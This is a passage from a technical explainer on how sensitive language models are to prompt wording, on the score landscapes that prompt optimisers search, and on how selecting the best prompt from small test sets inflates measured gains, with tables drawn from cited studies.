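| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference between styles. A test that is too small can miss a real difference, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of 2 points or more. The data ruled this out for every comparison of styles on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but for none on the two small distilled models (models trained to imitate a larger one).

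Small tests can easily mislead. On a shorter exam of 77 questions in the same study, the distilled Llama model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three styles, a statistically significant difference. Asking for only the letter appeared to add 17 points, but on the 1,037 questions, that style scored half a point lower than simply asking the question.

GPT-5's scores were stable partly because it answered nearly every question correctly. It missed only 12 to 15 questions under each style, so no more than about 2.6% of questions could have switched between right and wrong. For the distilled Llama model, up to three quarters of the questions could have switched without changing its averages. GPT-5 might be less stable on questions it gets right only half the time.

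### Typos and stray characters

Users make spelling mistakes and paste in odd characters. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on prompts altered in these ways. The table shows the drop in accuracy for the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | Stray characters before and after the prompt | Added persona or emotional phrase | Paraphrase |
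|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters, which badly hurt the small Llama model, lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points. Damaged words still lowered the scores of all the models, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about one point less than Llama-3.3-70B, a much older model. These drops are for the worst change of each kind, so an ordinary typo reduces scores by less. On MMLU, character-level typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 points.

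Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. One explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model's tidy wording may make a question easier, which would hide some of the sensitivity. GPT-5's larger loss may be partly due to its minimal reasoning setting, since it was very stable on the law school questions. But when the researchers tested reasoning directly, it did little to reduce sensitivity. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but only reduced its loss under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

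Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in results between question difficulty and changes to the prompt. Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The flip rate these shares imply depends on the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, half the variance corresponds to a flip rate of about 21% between two randomly chosen variants. At 90% accuracy, a quarter of the variance corresponds to 4.5%. The shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each variant once and so couldn't subtract the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

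Small drops can still change which model comes out ahead. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of those models already had similar scores, and a swap between two neighbours counts as a change in ranking, so the figure is mainly evidence that a narrow lead on a leaderboard means little.

### Agents and open-ended choices

An agent, a model that uses tools to complete a multi-step task, has more opportunities to go wrong than a model answering an exam question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer-service tasks for an airline and on general research tasks. They rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user. For example, a question about the population of a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

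Sensitivity varied widely between models, and the newest ones were generally a little better. Most models coped well when a tool failed or returned data in an unfamiliar format, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. The researchers call this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that a failed tool produces an error message, while the agent gets no signal when it misreads a request.

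Princeton measures sensitivity to wording by dividing a model's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a ratio of 0.872 for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 1.000 for its successor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The improvement is encouraging but rests on only 26 tasks. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 60% to about 53%, a difference of two tasks.

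A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that each task had the same outcome after rewording, because the ratio compares averages. GPT-5.5 was not fully consistent even without rewording. Its consistency score of 0.829 implies that if an identical task was run twice, one run succeeded and the other failed roughly one time in ten. For this agent on these tasks, run-to-run variation now seems to be a bigger problem than rewording.

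When a question has no right answer, testers have to measure which option a model chooses. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test that asks models, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Four models answered 262 reworded prompts four times each. Rewording did not change, to a statistically reliable degree, how often they put the subject to be protected, such as the dog, first. This result is an average, so changes in individual scenarios could have cancelled out.

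*PSF-Med* (2026) reports flip rates for nine models that answer questions about medical images, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the highest rate was 11 times the lowest. Swapping one word for a synonym caused the fewest flips. Rewordings close to a negation, which switch between asking whether a finding is present and asking whether it is absent, caused the most. Test authors are most likely to reverse the meaning of "yes" by mistake in these variants, so they need the most careful checking. But a tester who leaves them out and only swaps synonyms will probably underestimate how often a doctor's phrasing changes the answer.

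## Why small prompt edits can be a poor guide for search

Many people do hill climbing by hand, and many prompt optimisers (programs that propose and select prompt edits) automate it. Hill climbing assumes that prompts close to a good prompt tend to be good too. If they don't, editing a good prompt may be no better than writing a new one from scratch. It also assumes that some small edit will raise the score of any prompt that isn't already the best, and the search gets stuck when it reaches a prompt for which this is false.

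### Hills, foothills and plateaus

Researchers describe the problem using a score landscape, or fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology. Every possible prompt is a point on a map, prompts one edit apart are neighbours, and the height of each point is the prompt's score. A local optimum is a prompt that scores higher than all its neighbours although a better prompt exists elsewhere, like the top of a foothill. Hill climbing stops there because any one edit would lower the score.

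A landscape is rugged if scores change abruptly between neighbours and smooth if they change gradually. It can also have plateaus, where small changes leave the score the same. Plateaus are a problem for hill climbing too, because no edit looks better than any other. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), a study of piano fingering, measures plateaus separately from ruggedness.

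Getting stuck at a local optimum does little harm if it is almost as good as the global optimum. For this reason *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a paper on finding good settings for software, measures the number and quality of local optima separately.

### What counts as a small edit?

The picture depends on a definition of distance, and none of the usual ones works well for prompts. Edit distance counts the word or character changes needed to turn one prompt into another. By that measure, "Do mention prices" and "Do not mention prices" are close, while "Answer briefly" and "Keep your reply short" are far apart.

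An alternative is embedding distance, where a separate model turns each whole prompt into a list of numbers and the distance depends on the angle between two lists. Paraphrases usually end up close together, but so do many prompts that share a topic and ask for opposite things. The model that computes the embeddings is also not the model that has to follow the prompt. Most people think of distance between prompts as difference in meaning, but measuring that requires human judgement.

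The optimiser also determines which prompts are neighbours. If it asks a language model to revise a prompt, the neighbours are the revisions that model is likely to produce, and these may be complete rewrites. *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* found different landscapes for two ways of generating prompts. A claim that prompt landscapes are rugged therefore means little unless it specifies the distance measure and the source of the prompts.

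### Measuring ruggedness

The semivariogram, a tool from geology and mining, shows how quickly scores become unrelated as distance grows. For all pairs of prompts at about distance d, it takes half the average squared difference between their scores:

γ(d) = (1 / 2N) · Σ (a(i) − a(j))²

Here N is the number of pairs and a(i) is the accuracy of prompt i. Suppose there are four prompts. A and B are close together, as are C and D, but the two pairs are far from each other. The table shows the same four scores arranged in two ways.

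| Scores of A, B, C and D | γ for close pairs | γ for distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 82, 70, 74 | (2² + 4²) / 4 = 5 | (10² + 6² + 12² + 8²) / 8 = 43 |
| 80, 70, 82, 74 | (10² + 8²) / 4 = 41 | (2² + 6² + 12² + 4²) / 8 = 25 |

In the first arrangement, close prompts have similar scores, so the landscape is smooth. In the second, a prompt's score does not help predict its neighbour's. Four prompts could produce either pattern by chance, so real studies need many more pairs.

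Researchers then fit a curve to the values of γ. A common choice is

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁ · (1 − e^(−d/a))

The constant c₀, called the nugget, is the difference in scores that remains between prompts at almost no distance, and it includes measurement noise. The range, a, describes how far apart prompts can be and still have similar scores. Ignoring the nugget, the correlation between the scores of two prompts at distance d is e^(−d/a).

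### Two rugged tasks and a smooth one

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *SAGE* to prompts from their own optimisation runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the edits, and the prompts were for DeepSeek-V3.1. The three tasks were translating descriptions of financial formulas into code, carrying out multi-step jobs in everyday apps, and sorting items in financial texts into fine-grained categories.

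| Task | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| App jobs | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Financial categories | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The third landscape is much smoother than the other two. The researchers suggest that a rule that helps with one family of categories also helps with others. If the nugget is small, two prompts 0.1 apart typically differ by about 5.5 points of accuracy on the formula task, but only 2.3 on the category task.

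In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the correlation in accuracy is still 0.37 at the range and falls to 0.05 only at three times that distance. They therefore overstate the drop when they describe the range as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated. So even the rugged landscapes have some local structure for a search to use.

A more serious limitation is that the prompts came from the search itself. The sample contains only prompts that ranked in the top two at some point in a run, so most bad edits are missing, and a random edit could be more damaging than these figures suggest. The search also moved step by step from weaker prompts to stronger ones, so prompts from neighbouring rounds would have similar wording and scores. This could make the landscape look smoother than it is.

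Hill climbing improved accuracy even on the rugged tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested three versions, which differed in how they produced new candidates. Test accuracy rose from 67.5% to about 86% on the formula task and from 63.7% to between 78% and 80% on the app jobs. It rose less on the smooth task, from 70.7% to between 76% and 78%. The search may have worked on the rugged tasks partly because the edits weren't small. In two of the three versions, they invited Claude to restructure the prompt or try a completely different approach, and large edits can move the search from a local optimum to a better prompt without passing through the worse prompts in between.

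### When the order of edits matters

Small edits can mislead a search when the effect of one edit depends on another. Suppose a prompt contains two phrases, A and B, and the search may delete either.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Both phrases kept | 70% |
| Only A deleted | 72% |
| Only B deleted | 74% |
| Both deleted | 71% |

A search that tries A first deletes it, finds that deleting B as well would lower the score, and stops at 72%. A search that tries B first stops at 74%. Both are local optima, and which one the search reaches depends only on which deletion it tries first.

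In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) started with prompts made of solved examples and deleted one token at a time, keeping a deletion if it improved the score on a validation set. They normally worked from left to right. When they shuffled the order on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the runs ended at different prompts with very different accuracies. They ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model. Some of these local optima may be accidents of the validation examples, since a different set could favour other deletions.

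In one example from the same study, an instruction to work "step by step to be sure we have the right answer" gave an early OpenAI model 81.5% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems. Pruning it to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised accuracy to 86.7%. Someone who kept the sentence grammatical after every edit would not have found this prompt.

Biologists call such interactions between mutations epistasis. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) examined 155 landscapes that cover every combination of a set of mutations, and at most about 5% of the variants were local optima. Even a small share can trap a search, because hill climbing continues until it reaches a local optimum.

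### Edits that suit one task and harm another

An edit may also fail because it doesn't suit the task. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed individual steps from optimisation runs, recording what each edit added and how much accuracy changed on a fixed set of questions. They compared edits that added a given feature with edits that did not, after weighting the two groups so that their starting prompts were similar. In their main analysis of 2,095 steps, four associations remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

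| The edit added | Task | Difference in accuracy change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General directives such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points | Two datasets, but mostly one of them |
| Demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points | Two datasets |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Last letters of words | −6.0 points | One dataset |
| Requests that the model check its own reasoning | Last letters of words | +6.2 points | One dataset |

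If these associations reflect real effects, an optimiser that always adds the same kind of advice will help on some tasks and hurt on others. On the latter, it would keep proposing steps in the wrong direction even if the landscape were quite smooth.

As Gong and Wen acknowledge, the data can't show that the edits caused the changes. Optimisers often add stern directives when a prompt is already failing, and most edits change several things at once. Average accuracy on the arithmetic task was also already 97%, so an edit could add at most 3 points but take away far more. Gong and Wen found almost no correlation between room for improvement and gain across all the tasks, but a ceiling could still have affected the arithmetic result. Assigning edits to prompts at random would settle both questions.

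### Correcting failures again and again

In many optimisers, one language model critiques the answers and another revises the prompt to address the critique. Developers call the critique a textual gradient, after the gradient in ordinary model training, which is a calculated direction of improvement.

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how prompt edits can mislead a search. In one example, the starting prompt scored 74.1%. A revision based on a wrong answer raised accuracy to 88.9%, while one based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. But after 12 rounds of correcting failures, the prompt exceeded 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%, slightly below where it started.

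Another of their overgrown prompts, for yes-or-no questions, defines "project" to include TV shows, films, specials and spin-offs, which looks like a leftover from a single difficult question. It also tells the model to cross-check several reliable sources and compare its conclusion with a known correct answer, but supplies neither the sources nor the answer.

Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the prompt improves on the failures used to edit it but gets worse on other examples. The reported accuracies don't show whether the prompt was still improving on those failures. If it was getting worse on them too, the cause would be an overlong prompt whose instructions interfere with one another.

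The decline also seems to be an unusually bad case. STEVE accepts a revision only if it doesn't hurt performance too much on questions that the original prompt answered correctly. Without that check, scores on three test tasks still ended well above where they started, and only 1.7 to 3.5 points below the full method's. However, the researchers used separate validation questions to choose the final prompt from each run, so they may have picked a good early prompt from a run that later declined. These experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

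In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for overfitting in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running 100 rounds of feedback on 30 questions, and found none. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after the first, so the optimiser was not fitting the prompt to them. Giving the optimiser wrong answers usually did no harm either. The researchers think the feedback mostly produces general advice about format or persistence, and rarely anything specific to one question.

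The two teams' results may be compatible. Xu and colleagues used only failures in the runs that declined, whereas Melcer and colleagues used small batches of ordinary questions, which would include some answered correctly. The newer model may also cope better with long instructions.

Feedback can even improve the score for the wrong reason. One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts, used for puzzles about who is lying, included the rule that every puzzle has a definite answer. This is false, since "unknown" is sometimes correct. The mistake came from a critic model's feedback, and the optimiser turned it into a rule. The score rose because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. On a set with more undecidable puzzles, the same rule would probably lower the score.

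### Scores that rise on one set of questions only

*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) treated prompts as points in a graph, joined by four kinds of rewriting: shortening, lengthening, reordering and adding examples. The search expanded the two best prompts at each of two levels. On a reasoning task, the score rose from 40% to 80% on the development questions that guided the search, and from 20% to 50% on separate test questions. On summarisation, the development score rose from 40% to 60%, but the test score stayed at 30%.

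Taneja interprets this as overfitting, and may be right, but each task had only five development questions and ten test questions, so the rise from 40% to 80% on the development set is a difference of two answers. On question answering, the test score could not rise because it was already 100%. The experiment illustrates the danger but is too small to measure it well, and noise in such a small selection set can produce a false gain even without overgrown instructions.

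### Little left to gain

A search may also stall because no wording would help. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) defines headroom as the difference between the current score and the best score any text could achieve with the same model, settings and scoring. Nobody can measure headroom directly. Finding a better prompt proves that the headroom was at least as large as the improvement, but a failed search doesn't prove that there was none.

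Xu and colleagues' tests with a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, suggest that the room for improvement can vary widely between tasks. Their method raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.3% on school mathematics and from 18% to 52% on a hard counting task.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a better prompt can raise it, because the model may lack the necessary knowledge. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports a test of six approaches on very hard exam questions, where the starting accuracy was 10%. All six ended with two or three correct answers out of 30. One optimiser added rules about chemical notation and when a method from physics applies, but they didn't help on new questions. Thirty questions are too few to detect a small gain, but a second round with 100 also found no significant difference. In another experiment, the researchers capped answers at 150 tokens, and no prompt could make up for the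 limit.

### Many changed answers, almost the same average

The score landscape can be smooth even when individual answers are sensitive to small prompt edits, because the score is an average and gains and losses can cancel out. If a share f of n answers switches independently between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely, the average typically moves by about √(f/n). When 20% of answers switch, that is 6.3 percentage points with 50 questions, 3.2 with 200 and 0.6 with 5,000.

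Scores for the same set of similar prompts can therefore jump from one prompt to the next on a small test set but change smoothly on a large one. Making the model's arithmetic repeatable doesn't remove these jumps. It makes them the same on every run with those questions, so a search can reliably exploit them, but the gain won't carry over to new questions.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports a case where prompt edits changed a model's behaviour without improving its score. The researchers compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse, 31 prompts differed from the starting prompt, 14 for the better and 17 for the worse. These prompts mainly reduced either missed toxic comments or false alarms while increasing the other. The search was meant to improve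 a different score, which balances the two kinds of error for the group of comments the model handled worst. On that score, no prompt was distinguishable from the starting one. The largest gain was 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 that the best of 36 prompts would show by chance. On another dataset, two prompts did differ significantly, so the result depends on the task.

It may be common for many prompts to score almost as well as the best one. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports this for a toy problem small enough to score every possible prompt. The number of near-best prompts grew as the maximum prompt length increased.

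Melcer and colleagues tested small edits more directly by having Claude rephrase a prompt ten times in a row without changing its meaning. They found no significant improvement on any of three tasks. Choosing the best of several rephrasings at each step didn't help significantly either, although with only five such runs per task they could have missed a modest gain. When they asked Claude to improve the prompt instead, accuracy rose on two of the three tasks. This suggests that a useful edit usually has to change what the prompt asks for.

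### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes can operate in the same search, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rugged landscape | Score close paraphrases on thousands of questions, with repeated runs | Large differences that reappear on a second set of questions |
| Interacting instructions | Score the prompt with edit A, with edit B, with both and with neither | The effect of A changes when B is present |
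| Overfitting to failures | After each round, score the questions that prompted the edits and a fresh set | The first score rises while the second falls |
| Little left to gain | Try several very different prompts, including ones written by experts | None beats the current prompt on fresh questions |

Testing whether two phrases interact takes only four prompts: one with both phrases, one with each phrase alone, and one with neither. In the example with phrases A and B, deleting A raises the score by 2 points when B is present and lowers it by 3 points when B is absent, so the interaction is 5 points. A test set of 200 questions is usually too small to measure differences of this size.

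No published study has run all four tests on the same task, so any ranking of the explanations is tentative. Ruggedness is well supported for older models, where changing one separator character could move average accuracy by tens of points. For current reasoning models on exam questions, a plateau seems more likely, because scores under quite different prompts varied by less than 2 points. The pruning experiments provide good evidence for interactions, but the evidence for ordinary written instructions is limited. Overfitting to failures is plausible wherever an optimiser keeps adding rules. On the financial category task, SAGE's most elaborate method produced prompts of about 12,000 tokens and had the highest training accuracy, but it scored a point lower on the test than a simpler method whose prompts were a quarter as long.

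## Why the best-scoring prompt is often not the best prompt

A prompt search keeps the prompt with the highest score on a limited number of test questions. Because rewording a prompt corrects some answers and spoils others, a different prompt might score highest on another set of equally suitable questions, even if the server always returns the same answer to the same input.

### The error in comparing two prompts

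Suppose a new wording corrects 6% of an application's answers and spoils 4%. To measure the gain on a test set, give each question +1 if only the new prompt gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise, then take the average. The true gain Δ is 2 points, and the share q of questions on which one prompt is right and the other wrong is 10%. The variance per question is

v = q − Δ² = 0.10 − 0.02² ≈ 0.10

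With n independently chosen questions, the standard error of the measured gain is √(v/n). For 100 questions, that is 3.2 points, which is larger than the gain. The better prompt would score lower than the other about one time in five and tie with it about one time in ten. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to half a point takes 0.10/0.005² = 4,000 questions.

The value of v depends on how many answers the rewording changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports values from about 0.03 to 0.2 when small models rewrote their own instructions. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level requires the true gain, Δ, to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes n = 7.8·v/Δ² questions.

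| v | Standard error, 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions | Questions needed to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.3 points | 2.2 | 1.1 | about 590 |
| 0.10 | 7.9 points | 4.0 | 2.0 | about 2,000 |
| 0.20 | 11.2 points | 5.6 | 2.8 | about 3,900 |

These figures assume that both prompts are tested on the same questions. If each were tested on a different set of 100 questions and scored around 70%, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.21/100), or 6.5 points, because one set might be easier than the other.

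### What repeatable answers leave unsolved

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In one example, a model gets a random 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets a random 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the second isn't reliably better. Their correct answers overlap only by chance, so they disagree on about half the questions, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points.

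Prediction noise still matters when an application samples its answers. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that this noise usually exceeded data noise when both models answered the same questions, so averaging several runs per question can make a comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. These methods would probably help at least as much when comparing two prompts for the same model.

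Greedy decoding rules out averaging over repeated runs, since a second run only repeats the first. Also, when two answers are almost equally likely, a slight rewording can switch the output from one to the other, so the prompt gains or loses full credit for that question. Comparing prompts this way can therefore be noisier than sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores.

### The luckiest of several prompts

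Comparing several candidates adds a bias, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang divide the error in a measured gain into two parts. All the candidates in a round share the first part, because they are compared with the same current prompt on the same questions. If the current prompt happens to do well on those questions, every candidate's measured gain shrinks by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The second part is particular to each candidate, and made up 44 to 60% of the variance in Hu and Tang's runs. With v = 0.10, 100 questions and the variance split evenly, each part has a standard error of 2.2 points.

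If the candidates are in fact equally good, the one with the highest score still appears better than their average.

| Equally good candidates | Average lead of the best score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 points |

When the candidates do differ in quality, some of the lead is real. If their true quality has a standard deviation of s and the error particular to each has a standard error of e, the real share is

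h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If s is also 2.2 points, the best-scoring of four prompts leads the average by 3.2 points, and half of that lead reflects a real difference in prompt quality. If s is only 0.5 points, about 5% of the lead does.

Keeping the winner only if it beats the current prompt doesn't remove the bias, and makes it worse when most candidates are harmful. For example, a single rewrite that is truly 3.2 points worse than the current prompt, measured with a standard error of 3.2 points, will score higher by luck 16% of the time. In those cases it will look about 1.7 points better on average.

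### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested these predictions with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored them on a selection set, which it reused in every round, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured the real effect on another 600 held-out items per task.

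In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When the researchers chose each round's best candidate using 16 items, only 1 to 51% of its apparent lead over the round's average was real.

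Noise explains why a search accepts harmful rewrites, but not why the rewrites are harmful. The mismatch between edits and tasks that Gong and Wen described may be part of the reason.

The researchers pre-registered the main experiment, writing down their hypotheses and tests before the runs began. It compared selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, with eight runs for each size. The table shows, in points, the real gain on held-out items and the inflation, which is the final instruction's selection-set score minus its held-out accuracy.

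| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points with 16 items to 1–5 points with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

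The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains on TREC, as predicted, but not detectably on GSM8K. Loops with 16 items had made the model worse on Banking77 in earlier exploratory runs, but this didn't recur. Four of the eight runs lost some accuracy, but the average loss was only 0.6 points, while selection-set scores rose by 12.5. Two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did slightly worse than the simple one, contrary to the prediction.

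The large gains on TREC are partly due to a weak starting instruction, which was just "Classify the question." A hand-written instruction defining the 50 types raised the 7B model's accuracy from 37.2% to 54.5%, most of the gain that the best loops achieved.

Each loop stored the model's answers and reused them, so an instruction always had the same score on a given selection set. The inflation therefore did not require scores to change between tests. Some of the stored answers did depend on how the server had batched the requests. Up to 9.8% of the answers produced with the starting GSM8K instruction differed between runs, but once stored, an answer stayed the same for the rest of its run.

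*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, sampled at temperature 0.7 and scored on 40 selection questions. No large improvement was available. The loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of these brought no gain on 120 fresh questions. Those percentages are rough because, with v = 0.10, a 120-question test has a standard error of almost 3 points and would miss many small gains. The worst-affected model ended 4.9 points below its starting accuracy. Hu and Tang saw such declines in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones, so false gains are better established than real harm.

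### A newer model and two prompt optimisers

The problem also occurs with newer models and competent starting prompts. Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction the model had written in an earlier run. With 16 selection items, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They doubled the number of runs from four to eight after seeing the first results, so the p-values for the combined runs are only exploratory, but the effect was in the same direction in both sets of four.

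They also tested two widely used optimisers from the DSPy toolkit. GEPA repeatedly revises a prompt in response to its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a set of instructions, then searches among them. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts. The validation items served as the selection set.

| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain | Overstatement |
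|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

GEPA reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures cast no doubt on its published gains. They do show that the validation score is an unreliable measure of improvement.

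GEPA's real gain didn't grow with the validation set, whereas MIPROv2's doubled on TREC. This is probably because GEPA had 2,250 evaluations with either set size, which allowed a pool of 91 prompts with 16 validation items but only 9 with 256. The larger set made scoring more accurate but left fewer prompts to choose from. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, so its result shows the benefit of more accurate scoring alone. In three of its ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and it returned the starting prompt because that came first in the list.

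A much smaller overstatement can still reverse a decision. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. On average, the best candidate scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. In 67 of 176 comparisons, using that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default. Luck explains only part of the difference, because the reference value assumes a rule that spreads the choice over several good candidates instead of always taking the top one.

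### Can a lucky prompt block a better one?

When a search reuses its selection set, luck in one round carries over to the next. Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 80% but scores 86% on the selection set. The search would then reject a new prompt that has a true accuracy of 83% and scores 83%. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

It depends on the new prompt not sharing the old one's luck. A rewrite that keeps most of the wording may do equally well on the questions the old prompt got right by chance, score 89% and win, so the net effect is hard to predict from theory.

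The evidence is mixed. For instructions accepted in the first round, the overstatement with 16 items averaged 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 that the selection model predicts, although the prediction was several points off in individual settings. Later instructions had to beat a prompt that the loop had already selected on the same items. Their overstatement was only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for a fresh set. This is what we would expect if the current prompt had scored well partly by luck, making it harder for rivals to beat.

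It is less clear whether the higher bar makes the loops reject real improvements. In runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that appeared better than the current prompt fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that scored better on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. This gap suggests that the loops were rejecting many good rewrites, but most of the late held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out test, and may not have been real. The share of candidates with larger held-out improvements fell from 32% to 2.3%, nearly as steeply as the share that appeared better.

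Drawing new selection items in every round would prevent lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, where the loops accepted twice as many changes but finished with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3 when the items were reused. A high bar for accepting changes may help when most proposals are harmful. This is weak evidence at best, because there were only three runs of each kind and the runs with new items had fewer valid candidates per round.

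### What chance gives the best of 36 prompts

The overstatement in a search makes it hard to know what gain would be impressive. One answer is to calculate how well the best of N prompts would do if none of them were really better than the starting prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the study of toxic-comment prompts, does this by resampling:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the existing questions, allowing repeats.
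2. Recalculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on that set.
3. Subtract the gain that the prompt showed on the original test, so that only chance variation remains.
4. Record the largest result, and repeat the process 4,000 times.

The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline. The calculation uses the same resampled questions for every prompt, so it preserves any luck the prompts share.

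The researchers used this on three tasks and measured the model's balanced accuracy on the group it handled worst in each task. The groups were identities mentioned in comments, genres of text and languages.

| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Average by chance | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 5.0 points |
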